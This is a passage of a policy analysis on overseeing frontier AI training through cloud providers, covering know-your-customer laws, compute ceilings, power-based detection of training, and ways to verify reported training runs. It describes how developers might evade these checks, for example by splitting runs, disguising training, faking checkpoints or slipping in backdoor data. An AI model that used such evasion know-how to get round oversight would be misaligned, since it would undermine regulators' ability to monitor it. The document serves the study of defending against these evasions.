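### Two attempts to write duties into law

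In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule for US cloud providers. The first of its two triggers was any foreign customer opening an account, even a student in Lisbon renting one small server. The customer would have had to give a name, an address, a source of payment and contact details, and the provider would have had to verify the customer's identity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks.

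The second trigger was a foreign customer training a large model, provisionally one above 10^26 operations, that could help with malicious cyber activity. The provider would have had to report this to Commerce within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it.

The broad part attracted most of the criticism. Heim and colleagues cite a federal telecommunications advisory committee that thought identity checks on every foreign customer would do little against cyber threats and would harm privacy and American competitiveness. The narrow part was flawed because Tarn would have reported a German company's training run but not an identical one by Harrow, although the models would be equally dangerous. Commerce limited the rule to foreign customers because it was using emergency economic powers, which concern dealings with foreigners.

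Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

California's SB 1047 treated domestic and foreign customers alike. It applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, so Tarn's cluster would just have qualified. The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Tarn would have had to record Harrow's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether Harrow meant to train such a model. It would also have had to log the internet addresses from which Harrow used the cluster, keep its records for seven years, and be able to shut down Harrow's computing promptly.

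SB 1047 would not have required Tarn to report Harrow to anyone. The attorney general could have requested the records, but only with a reason to do so. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature left its duties for computing cluster operators out of SB 53 the following year.

| Scheme | Trigger | What the provider collects or does | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Compute at the level of the best current models | Identity, owners, purpose; reports high-risk customers | Proposal |
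| Heim and colleagues | Frontier-scale use | Records, checks on declared use, suspension | Proposal |
| Commerce rule, January 2024 | Any foreign account; foreign training of a large model | Identity and payment; a report on the training | Not finished by January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Enough compute for a covered model | Identity, payment, purpose, access logs; ability to shut down | Vetoed |

### Remote access to chips: the law in December 2026

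The federal rules that now apply to cloud providers are export controls aimed at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. The bureau's new rule restricts such rentals but still allows some, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

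The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

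"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it handles. If Tarn's chips reach their 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit values, each counts for 16,000 units, so 750 chips reach the limit. At Harrow's efficiency, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than any frontier developer. An operator also has to add together the totals for data centres that work as one.

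A provider in Malaysia now has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, a form of know-your-customer check. A separate January 2026 chip export rule in the Federal Register requires recipients of certain chips sold to China to run such checks on remote users. Neither rule concerns safety tests. Chips that never leave the United States are another gap. In *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres.

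Congress has been working to close the same loophole. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau control remote use of an item if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill passed the House 369 to 22 in January and was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A statement released by the Office of Sen. McCormick (2025) argued that under existing law the bureau "has no authority to require a license" for training on rented chips. A company challenging the November rule could quote that statement in court, and the bureau could answer that its rule licenses the movement of chips, not the cloud service.

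The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, is the proposal closest to a provider's report. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. Before telling officials anything about Harrow, Tarn would want the legal protection that banks have.

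None of the frontier AI laws fills the gap. The three state laws bind only developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists duties for developers and for the organisations that verify them, but none for cloud providers. The bill would cover Tarn only if Tarn trained a frontier model itself.

According to the summary, the bill bans new state rules that impose obligations on "AI developers". Tarn is not a developer, so California could arguably bring back SB 1047's duties on operators of computing clusters even after the bill passed. Cloud providers would presumably ask Congress to extend the ban to cover them.

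### Why recent laws chose developers

Legislatures that cover only developers probably do so mainly because developers have the test results. Once developers have to report, requiring reports from cloud providers too can seem redundant. Covering only developers also keeps the number of regulated companies small. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin praised the act for covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

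Heim and colleagues also found that the US government had only limited legal powers to use providers to oversee domestic customers, and that the Defense Production Act did not provide a permanent channel for reporting and checking. Cloud companies also have a settled position to defend, which is that cloud computing is not an export. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the remote access bill could badly disrupt the compliance systems that providers have built on that understanding over nearly twenty years.

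It was right to start with developers, and a regulator needs little help from Tarn to find a company that sells its model to the public. Tarn's help becomes useful when a developer trains in secret, keeps the model for internal use, or reports a training run as smaller than it was. In all of these cases, the present laws leave the regulator with only the developer's word.

### Objections and what providers can answer

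Customers pay cloud providers partly for secrecy. Egan and Heim note that some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Providers can still check identities and count chip-hours without seeing that data. But even without the code, information about Harrow's booking of 100,000 chips from February is commercially valuable, because a rival could use it to estimate roughly when to expect a new model. The regulator would therefore have to guard Tarn's notices as carefully as Harrow's own. If Harrow has already reported the run, Tarn's notice adds little to what officials know, so the loss of privacy falls mainly on customers who haven't reported.

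Customers might also move abroad. If Harrow rented a cluster in Norway to avoid Tarn's checks, it would still owe California its reports, because that duty follows the developer, but the regulator would lose the means of checking them. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider international coordination essential. They also expect conflicts, since a provider with data centres in many countries can face contradictory orders, and foreign governments may hesitate to buy from a company that reports to Washington. One way to reach providers abroad is to attach conditions to the chips, as the export rules do, but this works only while buyers everywhere prefer American chips.

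Cost is a weaker objection if the threshold is high. A provider with 2,000 chips like Tarn's would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations at Harrow's efficiency, so a law could exempt it on capacity alone. The exemption would have to count linked sites together, or a large provider could present itself as fifty small ones. Cost would be a stronger objection to a rule that applied to every account. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. A duty covering the few customers who spend tens of millions of dollars on a single job would cost far less.

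The hardest objection is that some cloud providers compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also trains competing models. If Anthropic had to tell Google the purpose of each large job, it would be disclosing its plans to a competitor. A receipt from the regulator avoids this because it only needs to show that the customer has filed. The law could also bar the provider's model developers from seeing the compliance files.

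A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer may keep quiet about the developer's problems. Heim and colleagues point to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, and warn of unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and eventually rules to keep providers and customers sufficiently independent. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. A cloud provider that owns part of its customer would not meet that standard, so a regulator should not treat its notice about that customer as independent.

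### When the developer owns the cluster

If Harrow bought the cluster from Tarn, it would be both customer and provider. It would have to verify its own identity, request a receipt from itself and decide whether to cut off its own access. This overlap is not unusual. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the giant cloud companies or in partnership with them, and that Google built data centres for its own products.

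Both proposals try to include such companies. Egan and Heim suggest that firms with enough in-house computing power might keep the same records as a provider. Heim and colleagues count an internal supplier as a provider, so that a company can't avoid the duties by relabelling its use. This closes the legal loophole, and the records would help an investigator later. But the regulator wouldn't gain an independent source of information, because Harrow would write both sets of records.

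Someone else would have to supply the outside evidence, and the chip seller is best placed to report capacity. Heim and colleagues mention a registry in which companies would report sales and transfers of the most advanced chips. A regulator could use it to learn that Harrow had received 100,000 chips, but not what Harrow did with them. Google designs its own AI chips, so the factory that makes them would have to report instead.

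The electricity company would also notice the cluster, because at an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, Harrow would draw 150 megawatts. If Harrow rented the building, the landlord would also know roughly what was inside. These companies have no expertise in AI, so it would be unfair to ask them for more than the size of the connection and the amount of power used.

Only someone with access to the cluster's job logs can connect the chips to a particular training run. Harrow's engineers have that access, which is a good reason to protect them if they report a concern. An independent verifier could have it too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier of a very large developer would have access to the company's records at any time. Congress could also require the verifier to compare the cluster's logs with the training runs the company had reported.

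That would still leave out a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue, because the bill's revenue test would exempt it from verification. The chip sale might be the only outside record of its cluster.

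## What a cloud provider can infer without seeing the training run

Tarn knows how many chips Harrow rented and for how long, so it can calculate the largest training run Harrow could have carried out, even though it can't read Harrow's code or data. Power and network readings can also suggest whether the chips were training a model or serving one to users.

### Records the provider already holds

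Cloud providers keep records of each job to bill customers and spot faults. The table draws on a list by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers.

| Record | Why the provider has it | Does encryption hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Billing | No |
| Network layout | The provider runs the network | No |
| Power draw | Monitoring the equipment | No |
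| Traffic between machines | Monitoring the equipment | Content only |
| Data moved in and out of the data centre | Metering, sometimes billing | Content only |
| Chip utilisation and memory traffic | Some providers collect it to improve their service | Not by itself |
| Code, training data and settings | Providers don't normally collect it | Yes |

Bills are the hardest of these records to falsify, because Harrow can use only the chips Tarn assigns to it. The network layout shows which of those chips could have worked together. Twenty thousand chips on one fast network can train a single large model, while the same number spread over fifty small sites is better suited to serving users.

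Encryption protects Harrow's data on the disk and as it moves between machines, and confidential computing protects code and data while the chip is working on them. Tarn still supplies the electricity and carries the traffic, so it can measure both. It might see one machine send another several gigabytes every second without learning what the data contains.

Chip utilisation is the measurement Tarn is most likely to lose. If Harrow rents whole machines and installs its own operating system, Tarn may have no software on them to read the chips' internal counters. It would then have to rely on power meters and network switches.

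### A ceiling on training compute

To turn these records into an estimate of training compute, a provider needs one short formula. It appears in Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so language model training usually reaches only 20 to 60 percent.

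Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips perform a total of 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They need 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time, but not necessarily the utilisation. It may not know the number format either. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and they typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The same 20,000 chips could therefore reach 10^26 operations in anything from one month to more than nine:

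| Utilisation | Days with 16-bit numbers | Days with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 289 | 145 |
| 40% | 145 | 72 |
| 60% | 96 | 48 |
| 100% | 58 | 29 |

A provider that wants a true ceiling on a customer's training compute should assume 100 percent utilization, which no real training run reaches and no customer can exceed. It should also assume the fastest number format the chip supports. Erben and colleagues recommend something similar for chips that handle several formats at once, and accept that this may overestimate the total.

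A provider can use a ceiling to show that small customers are below the reporting threshold. Over 90 days, 1,000 of these chips could perform at most 1.6 × 10^25 operations, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. That is less than a sixth of the American threshold, so the provider needn't ask what the customer was doing. Any customer with fewer than about 6,400 chips for 90 days would also fall below it. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25, the limit would be about 640 chips.

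A provider can infer much less from the ceiling when the customer is large. For 20,000 chips over 90 days, the ceiling is 3.1 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold. But if the customer trained with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, it performed only 6.2 × 10^25. Its bill would be the same if it had instead divided those operations equally among six separate models, or trained nothing and answered users' questions for three months.

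Readings from the chips' counters would narrow the range, because the provider could replace the assumed 100 percent utilisation with the actual figure. The result would still be an upper limit, since some of the operations might have gone into failed experiments or serving users. Erben and colleagues also point out that the utilisation counter on a shared chip can't separate one job from another. Power draw is a less accurate measure than the counters because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work a chip does.

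Even a loose ceiling helps a regulator check a developer's report. With 16-bit numbers, Tarn's ceiling for Harrow was 7.7 × 10^26 operations, so a reported run of 9 × 10^25, just below the American threshold, would imply utilisation of about 12 percent. The explanation might be innocent, such as other jobs on the same cluster, but the regulator could ask why the figure was so low.

The regulator should also publish the chip speed and utilisation it expects providers to assume, because the results are sensitive to both. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips performing 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. If each chip's speed is instead assumed to be 10^15 operations per second, about 38,000 chips would be enough over the same period and at the same utilisation.

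### How training differs from serving

Workload classification could settle some of the cases that the ceiling leaves open, because a large training run draws power in a regular cycle. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update. Power falls by roughly 30 percent during each exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second, according to the published measurements behind the model in Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Serving has no such regular cycle, because users' questions arrive at random and vary in length.

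Power use and internet traffic also give slower signals of whether a customer is training a model or serving one. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months, while the load from serving varies unpredictably. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) cite a study of cloud data centres in which peak demand left about 3 percent of the power supply spare during training and 21 percent during serving. Heim and colleagues also expect a training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a model that serves the public has to receive questions and send answers.

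An early test used records from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing system. The classifiers had to tell AI jobs apart across ten model designs, which is a different task from separating training from serving. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Real customers' software would vary more.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) addressed the more useful question of whether a chip is training a model. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. The chips ran jobs that included model training, model serving, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained on these readings classified jobs with at least 99 percent accuracy, even on a chip model left out of its training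 data. Tarn could use this method only on machines where it can access the readings.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cable instead of using the counters. They found that training stands out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step in which the chip writes new values for the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. Serving has no such step because it doesn't change the parameters. Each of their training recordings contained at least one complete update, but a five-second sample from a real customer might not.

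Kimpson and colleagues measured from furthest away, using a simulated power meter for a whole data centre. Their method follows the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down, as happens in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

| Experiment | Where it measured | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud | Individual machines | Over 3,000 jobs | 95% accuracy |
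| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips in a machine | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | The chip's power cable | 930 recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | The data centre's power supply | Simulation | At least 96% of training runs found, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute samples |

These are strong results for undisguised jobs, but none comes from a real cluster as large as Harrow's. This gap matters most for the power meter, because Kimpson and colleagues had no published model of serving to use, so they invented one and haven't checked it against real measurements. But a large cluster may be easier to classify than a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips harder to hide, since the traffic between chips provides extra clues. Customers who disguise training can lower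 the detection rates, though this usually makes the training less efficient.

Finer readings also create a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have recovered a model's design, and even its weights, from such physical signals. A provider that only needs to know whether a customer is training should therefore use the slowest meter that works and promptly delete the raw readings.

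### Mixed jobs and new kinds of training

Customers rarely use a cluster for only one thing. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modelled a data centre in which training jobs fill whatever chips users' requests leave free. The mixture smooths the total power draw, so it would be harder to distinguish the jobs using a meter for the whole building. Tarn can partly avoid this by measuring each customer's machines separately, but it can't separate two jobs that Harrow runs on the same machines this way.

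Some ordinary work also resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues list batch jobs, in which a finished model answers a large set of stored questions and all the chips run in step. Bulk testing is a batch job, so Harrow's own safety tests in May could set off the detector. Permitted fine-tuning could too, and the meter wouldn't show how large the run was or which customer it belonged to. Batteries installed at a data centre to protect the electricity grid can flatten the rhythm before it reaches the meter. The provider would then have to measure between the batteries and the chips.

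Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because it combines both activities. Writing answers to practice problems is the same computation as serving. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so a quarter of the operations look like serving if Wren trains on every answer. If Wren keeps only one answer in four, it writes four tokens for each one it trains on. Writing then takes eight operations per parameter for every six used in training, and the share that looks like serving rises to 57 percent.

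A classifier that counted only the obvious training would miss more than half of that compute, even though all three state laws count reinforcement learning towards the threshold. Gargiulo and Kulp's tests covered three forms of ordinary training but not reinforcement learning. Internet traffic might help distinguish reinforcement learning from serving, since practice problems can come from inside the cluster while users' questions come from outside. Until someone tests this on large jobs, a provider would be wise to treat "serving" as a provisional label for any customer that also develops models.

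### Why an accurate classifier raises so many false alarms

Reportable training runs are rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. Suppose cloud providers host 2,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are training runs above 10^26 operations and the rest involve no training. The classifier would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 61 other jobs, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

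The share falls further if 400 of those 1,990 jobs are smaller training runs. The classifier would correctly flag nearly all of them as training, even though they don't have to be reported. The regulator would then receive about 455 flags, of which ten would be for runs that must be reported.

Providers can improve these odds a great deal by first calculating the most operations each job could have performed with its chips and time. Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 jobs could have reached 10^26 operations, made up of the ten reportable runs, 20 smaller training runs and 70 other jobs. The classifier would then flag about 32 jobs, few enough for an official to look into by telephone, and nearly a third of the flags would be right.

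Longer observation reduces errors that happen by chance. A detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate for each five-minute sample would raise about three false alarms a day at a data centre doing no large-scale training, because a day has 288 samples. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the samples into a single decision. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, their combined test raised three false alarms. But the test assumes that an error in one sample doesn't make an error in the next more likely. A batch job that resembles training will keep resembling it for as long as it runs, so longer observation won't correct that error.

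Heim and colleagues think even a 5 percent error rate may be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous run. They argue that so few companies can afford frontier training that checking a few extra jobs would add little burden. Their scheme has a middle category, "potentially training", for jobs whose size or speed suggests they might be training runs but which don't meet every test.

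Which view is right depends on what happens after a flag. If Tarn only has to ask the customer for a receipt showing that it has reported, 61 false alarms a year across the industry are a minor nuisance. If a flag leads to a suspension, one false alarm could leave tens of millions of dollars' worth of rented chips idle. A flag should therefore be treated as a reason to talk to the customer, never as proof of a violation.

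Asking customers to declare their purpose in advance would remove most of the flags. If Harrow has told Tarn that it is training a frontier model and has shown a receipt, Tarn does not need to classify the job. The classifier is useful mainly for large customers who say they are doing something else.

### Pooling records across providers

A provider's ceiling covers only its own machines. Suppose Wren rents 5,000 chips for 90 days from each of three providers. Each provider would calculate a ceiling of 7.8 × 10^25 operations and clear Wren, but the three ceilings add up to 2.3 × 10^26. Developers can have ordinary reasons to spread a run over several sites. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the largest training runs already needed well over 100 megawatts, and developers struggle to find that much power in one place.

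A central register could add the records together. Drawing on Seferis and Fist's proposal, each entry would need at least:

- an identifier for the customer that is the same at every provider
- the start and end dates of the job
- the maximum number of operations and the speed at which the cluster could perform them
- the speed of the network between machines
- the amount of data the job exchanged with other sites

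Computing speed gives earlier warning than total computation. If Wren's three clusters together can perform 3 × 10^19 operations per second, the register would show in the first week that they could pass the threshold within 90 days. The data exchanged between the clusters helps show whether the three jobs are part of one training run, because sites training the same model have to keep sending each other updates, though newer training methods send less.

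The register would also have to record jobs far below the legal threshold so that they could be added together. Seferis and Fist suggest recording jobs from 10^24 operations if the legal threshold is 10^26. A job of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million at Harrow's prices and efficiency. The register would therefore hold records on many companies that will never train a frontier model.

Seferis and Fist would protect those companies by replacing their names with codes. A central body would have to issue the codes, because the totals would be useless if each provider invented its own. That body would also need to link subsidiaries to their parent companies. A reasonable rule would keep each customer's name secret until that customer's combined ceiling passed the legal threshold.

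Double counting is another problem. If Tarn leases chips to a reseller that rents them to Wren, Tarn and the reseller might both report the same chips, which would double Wren's total. Each entry should therefore identify the cluster as well as the customer.

Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten cloud providers to be capable of frontier training, so the technical work is limited. The main obstacle is legal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that American cloud providers still have no binding duty to share customer information with the government. A European register would also be difficult, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to a figure that Erben and colleagues cite.

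Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative: developers ask their cloud providers for usage data and submit it as evidence that they have complied. Harrow could get this data from Tarn within days, and it would support an honest report. But a developer that wanted to conceal a training run would not ask for data from the provider that hosted it.

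## Confirming what was trained without exposing the model

Harrow reports that it trained its June model in one run, on a stated set of data, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Tarn's bills and power readings can show that a run of that size was possible, but not that it produced this model. An outside checker, such as a regulator or independent verifier, has to confirm the claim without receiving the weights or the data, which are among Harrow's most valuable secrets.

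The checker can't simply repeat the run. That would cost about $430 million, and the weights wouldn't match exactly because small rounding differences between chips add up over three months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) frames the problem as one between a "prover" and a "verifier", and assumes that the prover will cheat only if it can still appear honest. A useful method therefore only has to give the checker a good chance of noticing cheating.

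Most of the methods rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing one character of a file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file. If Harrow sends the checker a hash of its training data in January, the hash reveals nothing about the data, but the checker will find out if Harrow swaps in different data in June.

### Training transcripts

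A training transcript is a record of a run that lets someone else redo any part of it. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other working values saved at intervals. A check based on Shavit's proposal would go like this:

1. Before training, Harrow sends the checker hashes of its settings and data.
2. During training, Harrow saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and hashes each one.
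3. When the run ends, Harrow hands over the complete list of hashes.
4. The checker picks segments at random, a segment being the stretch of training between two checkpoints.
5. For each segment, the checker loads the first checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

A match is good evidence that Harrow trained that segment as reported. The transcript also lists the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it processed, so the checker can calculate the training compute with the usual formula.

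Harrow could try to hide one long run by reporting it as several short ones, each below the compute threshold and each starting from the previous one's weights. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the checker can regenerate from a short number, called a seed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also calculate the seed from hashes of the data. Because the seed sets the order of the data, altering a single document would reshuffle all of it. This makes it very hard for Harrow to invent an innocent dataset that appears to produce the same model.

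Choi and colleagues also found a test that a checker can apply to every segment with little compute. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. If Harrow made up a checkpoint, or joined the end of a secret run to the start of an honest one, this effect would be missing. Using 1 percent of the data, the new tests take about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, which would cost Harrow $5.6 million. In experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the tests exposed joined runs, invented checkpoints and missing data. Retraining a suspicious segment also revealed an undeclared 5 percent of extra data from a different source.

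These tests would miss a modest amount of extra data hidden in a few segments, which can be enough to plant a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training and Harrow can't commit to it in advance. Choi and colleagues assume that the checker may see the weights and data, so the transcript alone doesn't protect Harrow's secrets.

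### How many segments to check

Suppose 1 percent of the segments in Harrow's transcript are false. A segment picked at random is honest with probability 0.99, and 300 of them are all honest with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The checker therefore has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false segment. For a false share f and n checks:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

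If only one segment in 1,000 is false, 300 random checks have a 26 percent chance of finding a false segment, and the checker needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a developer that lied about much of its run, but they can easily miss one small addition.

The number of checks hardly depends on the number of segments, so shorter segments make the audit cheaper. If Harrow saves 3,000 checkpoints, redoing 300 segments repeats a tenth of the run and costs about $43 million. With 30,000 checkpoints, one roughly every four minutes, redoing 300 segments costs $4.3 million. But Shavit notes that one checkpoint can take up terabytes, so Harrow would have to store at least 30 petabytes until the audit was over.

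The calculation assumes that Harrow can't predict or influence the draw. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) addresses this by having the company seal its records first. In the full design, the checker draws the segments using random numbers that a public service releases after the sealing. A simpler prototype, which generated the random numbers locally, was tested on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a model with 7 billion parameters. One of the ten randomly chosen steps had a false entry, and the checker caught it. The audit took 145 seconds and the training took 363, so checking a short run can take a large fraction of the time needed to train it.

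Xia and colleagues also tried directing more checks at steps with unusual statistics. When the trainer had changed the size of the model's updates, this reduced audit time by 49 to 67 percent. When the trainer had skipped updates, which left few unusual statistics, the audit took 38 percent longer than purely random checking. They set the number of checks knowing where the cheating was, which a real checker wouldn't know, so a regulator shouldn't count on the savings.

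### Exact or approximate replay

A checker who reruns a segment of training usually gets slightly different weights from the developer's, even if the developer reported the segment honestly. This happens because chips add long lists of numbers in parallel and round as they go, so adding them in a different order can change the last digit. The checker can accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or require the developer to train in a way that anyone can reproduce exactly.

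Exact replay slowed Xia and colleagues' training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent on matching chips and software. Nearly all of the slowdown came from forcing the chips to calculate in a fixed way, and hashing added less than 1 percent. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) made every step of a run reproducible even on different kinds of chip, including those in Apple computers, at about five times the cost of well-optimised training.

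OPEN-1B is the largest of these demonstrations to cover a model's whole initial training. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which took about 4 × 10^21 operations. Harrow's run is nearly 80,000 times bigger. Donaghy and colleagues also published the data and every saved checkpoint, which Harrow would never do. *OVIG* (2026) checks for an approximate match because exact replay is hard to combine with the software that makes large training runs fast. It compares the gradients, which are the corrections calculated at each training step, and allows for a measured amount of harmless variation.

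Cryptography could in principle remove the need to show anyone the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. But proving a whole training run takes more computation as the model's size and the number of training steps grow, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls the straightforward approach unrealistic for large language models. Its own method proves properties of the finished checkpoint but doesn't cover the training steps, so it wouldn't confirm Harrow's compute figure.

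### Attestation by the chip or server

With attestation, the checker relies on the hardware to record what happened. Harrow would train its model under confidential computing, in a sealed environment that even Tarn's administrators can't look into. The hardware hashes the software as it loads. That software then hashes the data, the starting weights and the finished weights. The hardware signs all the hashes with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those in Harrow's report, without seeing the model.

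In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system from an Intel server and one Nvidia H100 chip. It can attest to training, fine-tuning, testing and use, and link the statements into a chain. Recording the evidence added at most 5.6 percent to the time taken to train GPT-2 and 2.3 percent to the time taken to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters. These figures don't include the slowdown from the sealed environment itself.

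In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much the sealed mode slows training on one machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Training in the usual 16-bit format took 10 to 13 percent longer, entirely because the chips had to encrypt what they sent one another. Harrow's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 such machines, and the sealed mode also blocks the fast direct route between chips in different machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how that affects training, so nobody can yet work out Harrow's slowdown from their figures. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the older H100 leaves its own memory and its links to other chips unprotected, whereas the newer generation encrypts both.

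The checker has to trust the chip makers and everyone who can open the servers. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access to a server had undermined this kind of protection, including Nvidia's. Intel (2025) says its technology is not meant to stop such attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. This risk may be acceptable if Harrow rents from an honest cloud provider. But if Harrow owns the cluster, the company under inspection controls the building, so the checker would also need physical inspections.

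Shavit's proposal includes such inspections. Each chip would save a snapshot of its part of the model at random times, about once every ten days, and store the snapshot's hash where the chip's owner can't alter it. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for tampering and ask the owner for a transcript that explains each snapshot. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, examining 60 a year would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 2.5 × 10^26 operations within 30 days. Harrow's run is at least that large. But the chips would need special firmware, and Shavit's design still has unsolved problems.

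A more ambitious idea is to seal the chip in a case with a second processor that monitors it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would sign claims about the chip's work. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing key and could destroy the chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both new chip designs and additions to existing ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both this approach and proofs of training as still needing research and development.

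A signature also proves only which program ran. If nobody outside Harrow has read the program, its hash means little to a regulator. Someone the regulator trusts has to examine the code in a place that Harrow trusts.

### A trusted, isolated cluster

To protect secrecy, Shavit proposes using a small cluster that both sides have vetted, with no connection to the outside world. Harrow first gives the checker only the hashes of its transcript. Harrow later loads the checkpoints, data and code onto the cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports whether they passed, so the checker never handles the weights. The same cluster could also run safety tests on the final model and release only the scores.

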